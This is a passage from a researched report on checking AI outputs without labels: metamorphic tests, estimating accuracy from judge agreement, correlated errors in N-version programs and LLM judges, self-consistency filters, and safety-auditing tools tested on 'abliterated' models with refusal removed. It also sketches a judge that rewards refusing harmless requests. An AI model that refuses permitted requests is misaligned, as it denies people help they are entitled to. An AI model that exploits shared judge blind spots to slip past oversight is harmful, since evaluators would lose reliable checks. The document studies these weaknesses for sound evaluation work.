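*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced a way to find faults when there is only one program and nobody knows the right output. The tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way correct outputs must be.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two places. On a large map, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives 34 km in one direction and 31 km in the other, at least one answer is wrong. The tester compares distances rather than routes, since two different routes may be equally short. The tester can also pick a point on the route and ask for the distances from A to that point and from there to B, which should add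 up to the original distance.

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines such a relation as a necessary property of the function under test. Correct programs always satisfy it, so a violation reveals a fault, but incorrect programs may satisfy it too. A program that doubles every distance would pass both route tests. A program that adds 10 km to every distance would pass the reversal test but fail the other, because the sum of the journey's two parts would include the extra 10 km twice.

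Testers therefore have to choose relations with likely faults in mind. Chen, Cheung and Yiu describe a search program that repeatedly halves a sorted list but skips an item whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in sixth place but fails to find 18 and 40, the numbers on either side. They advise following each successful search with searches for the neighbouring items, because a program with this kind of fault can still return a correct answer.

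A relation that isn't necessary for correctness produces false alarms. For example, on a map with one-way streets, the distance from A to B may differ from the distance back.

MARIA's input-stability tests, which reword or reorder applications, are metamorphic tests. A change in score may be justified if the rewording drops a detail. A model can also pass these tests while scoring the wrong thing. For example, a model that gives longer applications higher scores would pass every reordering test, because reordering doesn't change the length. A tester could detect this flaw by padding an application with repeated text and checking that the score does not rise.

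### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With one more assumption, evaluators can estimate accuracy itself from agreement. Statisticians have done this since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* estimated how often observers made mistakes in patients' records without knowing the true answers.

Their procedure alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating how reliable each observer is. It can begin with a rough guess at each true answer, such as the majority view. The statistician calculates how often each observer departs from those guesses, then revises the guesses by giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the results settle. According to the user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, the same model works for diagnostic tests.

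The standard model assumes that errors are independent: once the true answer is fixed, one observer's mistake does not make another's more likely. For yes-or-no questions, this assumption leads to a simple formula. Two judges with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two judges that are each 80% accurate are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time.

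An evaluator can't work backwards from a single agreement rate, because judges with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70 also agree 68% of the time. A third judge solves this problem by providing three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the exact solution. Under independence, 2a − 1 equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the first judge's accuracy, p₁, satisfies

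(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

where a₁₂ is the agreement rate of judges 1 and 2, and so on. Suppose the three rates are 74%, 66% and 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first judge's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. For larger groups of classifiers, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, develop a method based on how the classifiers' answers vary together.

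The evaluator also has to assume that the judges do better than chance. If three judges were each right only 20% of the time, any two of them would agree 68% of the time, the same as if each were right 80% of the time.

### How shared errors distort the estimate

If errors aren't independent, the agreement rate depends on how often two judges are wrong together. Platanios and colleagues give the general formula

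a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates and e₁₂ is the share of cases on which both are wrong. Take three judges who are each right 80% of the time, and suppose every pair is wrong together on 15% of cases instead of the 4% expected under independence. Each pair now agrees 90% of the time. An evaluator who assumes independence will infer an accuracy of about 0.95, although it is still 0.8. The estimated error rate is about 5%, roughly a quarter of the true one. The agreement rates give no warning, because three independent judges with an accuracy of 0.95 would produce practically the same rates.

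The general formula also shows that the agreement rate of two equally accurate judges equals their accuracy only if they share exactly half of their errors. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four cases. Two classifiers are each right on two of them, and they agree on two, one that both get right and one that both get wrong. Agreement and accuracy are both 50%, but only because one of each classifier's two errors is shared.

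Shared errors distort the estimates more when only some of the judges share them. Suppose two models and a human are each right 80% of the time. The models are both wrong on 15% of cases, while the human's errors are independent of theirs. The models then agree with each other 90% of the time, and the human agrees with each model 68% of the time. The three-judge formula gives each model an accuracy of 0.95 and the human 0.70. Torrance (1994), a master's thesis on estimating error rates from several observers, describes this pattern, in which the estimated error rates are too low for dependent observers and too high for independent ones. An organisation that relied on such estimates might replace the human, the only one of the three likely to catch the mistakes the models share.

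Platanios and colleagues also offer a method that does not assume full independence. Without that assumption, the unknown error rates always outnumber the agreement rates, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. They choose the solution in which errors are as close to independent as possible. They tested the method on four programs that decide whether a phrase belongs to a category such as "river" or "fruit". Across 15 categories, the estimated error rates were off by about 0.5 percentage points on average. When they used three of the programs and assumed full independence, the estimates were off by 2.8 points.

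The four programs used different evidence, such as spelling or the surrounding verbs, and their developers had worked hard to keep the programs' errors independent. The errors were still far from independent, and on average the rate at which two programs erred together differed from the rate expected under independence by about eight times the expected rate.

The method did worse on a second task, in which classifiers used brain scans to identify which passage of a novel someone was reading. Its estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and by 4.4 points with eight. The method can also fail completely. In the example of three judges who agree 90% of the time, a solution with fully independent errors fits the data perfectly, so the method would select it and again estimate accuracy at 0.95.

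Evaluators can improve such estimates with outside knowledge. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) use logical constraints between categories in a later paper, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. For example, nothing can be both a city and a fruit, so if one classifier calls an item a city and another calls it a fruit, at least one is wrong. On four real data sets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But these constraints can't expose the error if every classifier calls a city a fruit.

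### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers proposed it for safety-critical systems on the assumption that separate teams would make different mistakes. Some also argued that it would make testing cheaper, because testers could run two versions on many cases and treat the output as correct whenever the versions agreed.

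Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each version so that they would not filter out the same faults from every version.

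Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared its results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They also gave the students a shared function for comparing numbers, because harmless rounding differences in the earlier experiment had made correct programs disagree and look faulty.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

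Versions written by students at different universities also failed on the same tests. In a million tests, one version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 tests, whereas independent failures would have coincided on about two.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student covered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

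Supporters of N-version programming objected that better development methods would have prevented the common failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than the programs in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also cite a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed with a method close to the one the critics favoured, which also found that failures were not independent. Different faults could make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults was not enough to establish independence.

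Agreement was still useful in the experiment, because voting made failure much rarer. According to the reply, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001, so the groups failed around 40 times as often as the independence assumption implies.

These figures also don't measure how often versions agreed on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted a common failure whenever two versions were wrong on the same input, even if their outputs differed, so comparing outputs would have revealed some of these failures. The experiment used one small problem and student programmers, so the numbers may not apply to other software.

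### Why separate work does not guarantee independent errors

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers make mistakes in the same places. Judges who never influence each other can share errors for the same reason. Suppose every judge is right on the easy half of applications and right 60% of the time on the hard half, where the judges' errors are independent. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall, but two judges are both wrong on 8% of applications, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all applications. They agree 76% of the time, and an evaluator who assumes this overall independence will infer an accuracy of 86%.

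Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the levels of reliability that life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that two versions fail together at most once in a billion runs, testers would need about three billion runs without a joint failure. With that many runs, they could test the combined system directly and would not need to assume independence.

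The question has become more practical because LLMs make it easy to produce extra versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. Separate runs of one model have even more in common than students at two universities. Using different models does not solve the problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten LLM judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine provides about as much as two.

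An evaluator can avoid assuming that judges err independently by considering every combination of right and wrong answers that fits the observations. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) does this, including combinations in which the judges share errors. Suppose an organisation requires each of two judges to be right on at least 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and they disagree on 25. Exactly one judge is wrong each time they disagree, so at least one of them made 13 or more mistakes and fails the requirement. If they disagree on only 5, they may have made anywhere from 5 to 195 mistakes between them, so the evaluator can't tell whether either judge meets the requirement.

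## Experiments on consistency with the answers held back

Theory does not establish how often AI systems repeat the same mistake in practice, but researchers can measure this on tasks with known answers. They hide the answers, compute a label-free score such as self-consistency, and use it to accept or reject each output. Then they reveal the answers and count how many of the wrong outputs were rejected.

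A good result on such a test can mean that accepted outputs have a low error rate, or that few of the errors are accepted. If a filter accepts nearly everything, the accepted outputs may have a low error rate and still contain most of the errors, which nobody will then check.

The design also limits researchers to tasks with an answer key, so they mostly use exam questions and short programming exercises. Scoring an application that deserves either a 3 or a 4 would not fit, because it has no single correct score.

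### What a consistency filter lets through

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams. In the fourth, FinQA, the model has to work out numbers from financial tables.

They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. They then compared the model's answer to the original question with its answers to the three variants. If the four answers scored at least 0.8 for consistency, on a scale from 0 (all different) to 1 (all the same), they counted the original answer as consistent. This produced 23,170 observations:

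| | Consistent (accepted) | Inconsistent (rejected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19,579 | 1,577 | 21,156 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 | 2,014 |
| Total | 20,792 | 2,378 | 23,170 |
| Share wrong | 5.8% | 33.7% | 8.7% |

Consistency clearly helps predict whether an answer is correct. Rejected answers were wrong almost six times as often as accepted ones, and an organisation that used only the accepted answers would cut its error rate by a third. But the accepted answers still include 60% of all the errors, while accepting the same number of answers at random would let through 90%.

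The share of errors that passed varied with the type of question. It was 48% on the easier of two exams for financial analysts and 83% on FinQA, where the models had to calculate an answer instead of choosing one.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova argue that a stricter threshold would not help, because the rate of consistent errors barely falls as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. Their formula makes this almost inevitable for multiple-choice questions. Four identical answers score 1, while three matching answers and one different answer score about 0.59. No score between those two is possible, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 accepts an answer only when all four match.

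They also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical across all variants, which they take as evidence that the model has a fixed preference for a wrong answer. The 942 identical errors equal the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice sets, and the other 271 equal the number on FinQA, so the 77.7% probably reflects the mix of question formats rather than how fixed the errors are. A model that chose a particular wrong option only 80% of the time would still choose it in four straight answers 41% of the time, and a longer series of answers might expose the error.

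The effective sample is also smaller than 23,170, because those observations come from 800 questions, an average of about 29 per question. One difficult question can contribute many errors, but the very small p-values that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova report assume that the observations are independent.

Asking a second model would catch fewer of these errors than it would if the two models erred independently. On 4,264 items that both models answered, independent errors of any kind would have coincided about 45 times. Both models were wrong on 282 items, or 6.3 times the expected number. They were both consistently wrong on 159 of these, which alone is 3.5 times the expected number. If their error rates are similar, each model was wrong on about 10% of the items, and the other model also got about two-thirds of those wrong. Comparing their answers would still reveal the items on which they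 chose different wrong answers.

### Fifty answers to the same question

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used many more answers per question. For a course assignment, 53 graduate students tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each time they ran a question, they collected 50 answers, for a total of 265,000. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

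Ding measured self-consistency across the 50 answers, then checked whether the most common answer was correct. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between self-consistency and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On this scale, 0 means no tendency for more consistent answers to be correct more often, and 1 means a perfect ordering.

The largest model had one of the weakest links between consistency and correctness. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Its error rate across all GPQA cases was 52%, so accepting only the consistent answers hardly improved on accepting all of them. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better when students asked it to reason step by step. The table compares these results with the financial test. The last column is approximate for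 Ding's data because it comes from rounded figures.

| Models and questions | Accepted | Wrong overall | Wrong among accepted | Share of all errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 90% | 9% | 6% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 77% | 52% | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, GPQA | 59% | 42% | 28% | 39% |

An 80% threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed error rate. An organisation that read about the 6% error rate in finance and applied the same rule to a harder task could accept answers nearly half of which were wrong.

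The students' data are weakened by the fact that the students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record model versions. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Ding did not include models trained to reason at length before answering. In May 2026, Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions, a single prompt and 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini, averaging 0.89 against 0.82, and both were right 48% of the time. The sample was too small to confirm that consistency was a worse guide for the larger model.

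Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten answers each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, although each comparison covers only 12 to 15 questions.

Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions look ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. A good model would answer such a question consistently and be marked wrong every time, so faulty keys make consistent errors look more common than they are.

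### Repeating the question and reordering it

Ding also tested whether the models' answers changed when the options were reordered, which is directly relevant to the marginal-risk method because it uses both self-consistency and input stability. For each of 48 GPQA questions, Ding collected 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

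A model biased toward certain answer positions can give the same letter 50 times, so a tester who repeated only the original prompt would have missed the bias. Shuffling the options exposes it. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, although there were so few questions that the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Answers can also change when a different person writes the prompt. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the students' data and compared pairs of 50-answer runs in which GPT-4.1-mini answered the same question. The most common answer differed between the two runs in 40% of the GPQA pairs and 82% of the AIME pairs. Even when at least 98% of the answers in a GPQA run agreed, the other run had a different most common answer 17% of the time. The runs could differ in wording and in unrecorded settings,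 so the comparison doesn't isolate chance variation. It does suggest that some of the consistency was specific to a particular prompt, and that repeating one scoring prompt ten times would overstate how stable an application's score is.

### Why a model agrees on a wrong answer

Repeated answers can agree on a mistake because the model tends to pick one wrong answer, or because something else links the answers within a run. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. For each run that settled on a wrong answer, they used other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model picks each option. They then simulated independent answers with those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement.

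For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The students' different prompts could explain the rest. A simulation that let the model's preferences vary between runs produced more agreement than there was in the AIME data.

The researchers also collected new data from five models with publicly available weights, using one fixed protocol. For these models, the tendency to give particular wrong answers explained essentially all the agreement. It isn't clear whether the contrast with GPT-4.1 comes from the models or from the way the data were collected, because both differed.

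If attraction is the main cause, taking more samples and choosing the most common answer can lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The most common of 50 independent answers then has about a 1% chance of being right, compared with 30% for a single answer.

### Better results on short programs

Valentin and colleagues tested their disagreement measure on 16 models and two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (426 tasks). Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers generated 1,000 inputs by altering the exercises' test inputs, ran a random pair of programs on each, and flagged the task if any pair gave different outputs. They then compared the programs with the official solutions.

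This flagged an average of 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, but their theorem already rules them out for tasks with a single correct output.

They also ranked the 16 models twice, once by the share of tasks with no disagreement and once by the share with no errors. The rank correlations between these orderings were 0.92 and 0.94. However, the models ranged from the small Ministral 8B to Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that differ widely in skill are easier to rank. The method would be less useful for choosing between two similar models than these correlations suggest.

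Generating more programs per task helped much more than adding test inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the share of faulty tasks flagged rose from 40% with two programs per task to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. The cost of generating the programs for the whole set rose from about $2 to $9 and then $44.

Temperature also affected the detection rate. At a setting of 0.2, GPT-4o's programs were more alike and the method flagged 54% of the faulty MBPP tasks, compared with 81% at 1.0. An organisation that lowers the temperature to get steadier outputs may therefore make the remaining errors harder to find. The marginal-risk method would count the steadier outputs as an improvement, even if accuracy stayed the same.

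### Why the results for code and finance differ

Checking for disagreement identified two-thirds of the faulty programming tasks, while checking for inconsistency identified only 40% of the wrong answers in finance. These results can both hold because the researchers counted faulty tasks in one case and wrong answers in the other.

Valentin and colleagues counted results by task. If nine of ten programs contain the same bug and the tenth is correct, the method will probably flag the task. That counts as a success, even though the method doesn't identify the correct program and a majority vote would choose one with the bug. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova counted individual answers and checked whether each wrong one would pass.

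Evaluators also have more chances to see a difference between programs than between short answers. Two faulty programs go undetected only if they behave alike on every input in the comparison. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models that choose wrong answers at random will pick the same one a third of the time, and evaluators have nothing else to compare.

Valentin and colleagues measured variation between samples by asking for new programs from the same description, while Zhang, Gondara and Novikova reworded the question and collected four answers in all. Rewording can reveal sensitivity to phrasing, but a model that misunderstands the underlying concept may misunderstand it in every version.

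The gap narrows when both tests use the same kind of measure. In finance, accepting only consistent answers reduced the error rate by a third. On MBPP, programs gave the wrong output 30% of the time across all tasks and 19% of the time on tasks with no disagreement, a reduction of just over a third. On HumanEval, the rate fell by more than half, from 11% to 5%. These reductions are a better guide to what an organisation gains by trusting answers that agree than the share of tasks flagged is.

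### Self-consistency and medical mistakes

Some evidence suggests instead that more consistent systems make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether a model endorses its own work by asking it to produce something with a given property and then asking it whether the output had that property. In one of their twelve tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to answer the new question. This kind of self-consistency is different from giving the same answer on repeated runs.

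Among ten models, the more self-consistent ones reproduced more of the doctor-confirmed medical mistakes in a collection, after adjustment for scores on a medical exam benchmark. A consistency score 0.2 higher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 25% higher estimated odds of reproducing a mistake.

This finding depends on comparisons between ten models. Mancoridis and Hitzig analysed 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept and found that a given model was no more likely to make mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently (p = 0.66). The difference between models was statistically significant after they allowed for repeated measurements of the same models and concepts (p = 0.036), but any trait that varies between companies or generations of model could produce it.

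The association also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, which checks whether a model will write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. They acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. The study does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it gives an organisation a reason not to base its choice of medical model on whether the model approves of its own answers.

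### Whether an outsider can foresee failures

Consistency tests measure a system's outputs. Predictability can also mean being able to tell from the input alone that the system will fail. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested whether a separate program, which they call an assessor, can do this for language models. The assessor reads a question before the model does and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

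An organisation can use these estimates to reject risky inputs or send them to a person. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "predictably valid" for cases where someone can reliably anticipate that a system will work. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure this as the largest share of questions that the model can accept while its error rate stays below a chosen limit, such as 10%. They point out that predictability alone would be a poor target, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

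In one experiment, researchers trained simple assessors on the past results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, then tested them on new questions from the same set. Each assessor's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Most assessors scored close to 0.5, and the best scored near 0.7.

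At an error limit of 20%, the best combinations of model and assessor could accept a good share of questions. That limit was not demanding, because the most accurate model already answered 75% correctly. The accepted share dropped sharply at limits of 10% and 5%, and fell almost to zero at stricter ones, so an organisation that can tolerate only rare errors could not have used these assessors to define a safe range of inputs.

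The assessors also did worse on a different set of reasoning questions, BIG-Bench Hard. An assessor learns from past successes and failures that someone has labelled, so an organisation with no labels of its own would have to train its assessor on other tasks, which is the situation in which performance fell.

On the same scale, the accept-or-reject rule in the finance experiment would score 0.66, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues report values from 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement between repeated answers. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that checking consistency works at least roughly as well as simple attempts to predict failure in advance. Assessors, however, can stop an input before the system acts on it. The *PredictaBoard* assessors were basic and none of the models was newer than GPT-4o, from 2024, so better assessors or newer models may give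 different results.

### Triage, ranking and unstable cases

These experiments support using inconsistency to decide what people should check. If staff had reviewed all 2,378 inconsistent answers in the finance test, they would have found 801 errors, about one in three answers. Reviewing the same number at random would have found about 207. Reviewing only the inconsistent answers would still have missed the 1,213 consistent errors, which make up 5.2% of all answers.

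Checking for consistency can also reduce computation. In a simulation with the students' data, Ding stopped asking for more answers once a consensus had formed. This reduced the average number of answers from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate.

Ding also simulated sending questions with low consistency from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. The best version of this scheme reached 36% accuracy, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1-mini answered every question. The scheme sent the hardest questions to GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate on them. Similarly, an organisation that passes disputed applications to a third reviewer relies on that reviewer being better at disputed cases than the first two.

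The evidence for ranking systems by consistency is strongest for code that evaluators can run on many inputs. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini on GPQA but slightly less accurate, and the same was true of Claude Opus 4.7 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical mistakes, the order tended to reverse. Scoring applications is more like the question-answering tests than the programming ones, so a team doing it has little reason to assume that the more consistent of two models is more accurate.

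Evaluators can find further unstable cases by comparing answers to different questions. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set of dates or places. If a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, at least one of those answers is wrong, even if the model would give the same three answers every time. The researchers estimated the share of comparisons they would have to reverse to fit the answers into a single order. For GPT-4o, this share ranged from 1% to 14% across three sets of dates, while for some smaller models it exceeded 60%.

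A team could run the same check on applications by asking the model which of two is stronger and looking for circles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A circle would show that the comparisons cannot produce a consistent ranking, even where reasonable reviewers might disagree about any one pair. The check would miss a model that got every comparison backwards, because a reversed ranking contains no circles.

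## Checking the scorer when labels are few

A simple program can check whether two multiple-choice answers match, but scoring a conversation or a written justification requires reading it. Evaluators who can't afford human readers usually use an automated judge, and any fault in the judge can affect every score. Some tests of a judge need no labels, and others need only a few hundred.

### Three checks that need no labels

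Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models when no labelled safety test exists for its language and sector. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. An auditor plays a user, working from a written scenario, and the target (the model under test) replies over several turns. A judge then grades the conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The score is the average grade, rescaled to 0–100. They also report the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0.

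They ask whether the tool passes three checks before anyone relies on its scores:

1. It separates a safe model from an unsafe one. The unsafe model is an "abliterated" copy of the safe one, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests.
2. Its scores depend more on the target than on the choice of auditor or judge.
3. Its scores settle down when evaluators repeat the test.

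The first check needs no labels because evaluators already know which copy is less safe. A team that scores applications could run a similar check by deleting the evidence of past work from a strong application and seeing whether its score falls.

Gautam and colleagues ran the checks on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. The targets were safe and abliterated versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models at least as large as the target, with up to 122 billion parameters. The team ran each combination ten times.

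For the first check, they calculated the probability that a random run of the safe version scores above a random run of the abliterated one, where 0.5 again means chance. With the largest auditor and judge, the results were 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. The lowest result with any combination of the two largest auditors and judges was 0.89.

For the second, they compared the variation in scores that each factor explains with the variation that no factor explains. They used partial η², which is the first amount divided by the sum of the two. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (These values need not add up to 1.)

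This result is inflated because half the targets had lost their safety training, which creates large differences between targets. With only the safe versions, the values were 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, and the uncertainty ranges for target and auditor overlapped slightly. The safe-only case is the one that applies to an agency choosing between ordinary models.

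For the third check, they compared averages of fewer runs with the average of all ten. For safe models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and they concluded that ten runs give scores stable to about one point. However, the gap would have shrunk ninefold however unstable the scores were, because leaving out one of ten runs always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it. If the runs vary independently, a ten-run average for one scenario would typically be off by nearly 3 points.

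### The same checks on a second tool

Gautam and colleagues also tested Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic that rates conversations on 38 dimensions. Its "concerning" dimension passed all three checks, with a separation of at least 0.99 in every combination they tested.

Other dimensions failed. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mostly on the target, but they did not reliably distinguish safe models from abliterated ones, since separation was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three sizes. On "admirable", the choice of judge accounted for at least as much of the variation in scores as the target did (0.26 against 0.20). Thirteen dimensions never registered anything.

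These failures show that a tool's scores don't pass the checks automatically. But Gautam and colleagues set out only to show that at least one Petri dimension passes. A team that tries 38 dimensions and keeps those that pass should retest them on new scenarios, because some may have passed by luck. Gautam and colleagues suggest trying the checks on deliberately useless scoring tools as a next step.

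### What passing does not prove

Gautam and colleagues stress that a tool can pass the checks without measuring safety in real use. For example, a judge that gave a 4 whenever the target refused a request and a 0 whenever it helped would separate safe models from abliterated ones, and its scores would be repeatable and depend mainly on the target. But it would also give a 4 to a model that refused a harmless request, such as a parent's question about how to apply for a nursery place.

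They compared their judges with GPT-5 rather than with human experts, so a judge could do well while sharing GPT-5's errors. The smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The two largest local judges did so for about 10% of those cases, and GPT-5 did so for 4% on a second run.

The auditor's strength also affects the comparison. A weak auditor puts too little pressure on the target, while a very strong one pushes even safe models towards low scores, so the differences between models disappear. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend an auditor suited in ability to the models under test, and ask users to report which one they chose.

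They also treat any change of scenarios, auditor or judge as creating a new instrument that needs its own checks. Their example of a purchasing decision, which compares the Borealis and Google Gemma 3 model families, doesn't meet this standard because it uses 36 scenarios and the checks covered only eight. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 43.7 with a critical rate of 15.3%, and Gemma scored 37.6 with a critical rate of 22.8%. Based on the published spread between runs, the 95% interval for the 6-point gap is about 2 to 10 points. This interval doesn't account for the choice of scenarios.

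On scenarios about language, Borealis had the higher critical rate by 3.8 points, so the better choice depends partly on which failures matter most to the agency. Borealis also passed only 21.7% of the scenarios, and an agency could reasonably reject both models.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

An organisation with some human labels can compare the judge's verdicts with them. The percentage of matching verdicts is easy to misread because two raters can often agree by chance. If each passes 90% of items at random, on average they both pass 81% of items and both fail 1%, so they agree on 82%.

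Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two raters agree on 90% of items, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or only 0.44. A judge that passed everything would also agree 90% of the time with a human who passed 90% of items, but its kappa would be 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with existing labels on three benchmarks. In one of them, MT-Bench, human experts had picked the better of two answers or called a tie. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

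Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can't explain all of it. They say the three verdicts were about equally common, so chance agreement would be about a third and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the best judge's kappa was 0.51. The percentages also leave out every comparison that the experts called a tie. If the kappas include the ties, 0.51 implies about 67% agreement across all comparisons. Leaving out ties would then have raised this judge's score about as much as ignoring chance did. An organisation would make the same mistake if it dropped borderline applications when testing a judge.

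A judge's rank on one benchmark also poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness instead of preference. The MT-Bench kappas were close together, so small differences could change a judge's rank by several places.

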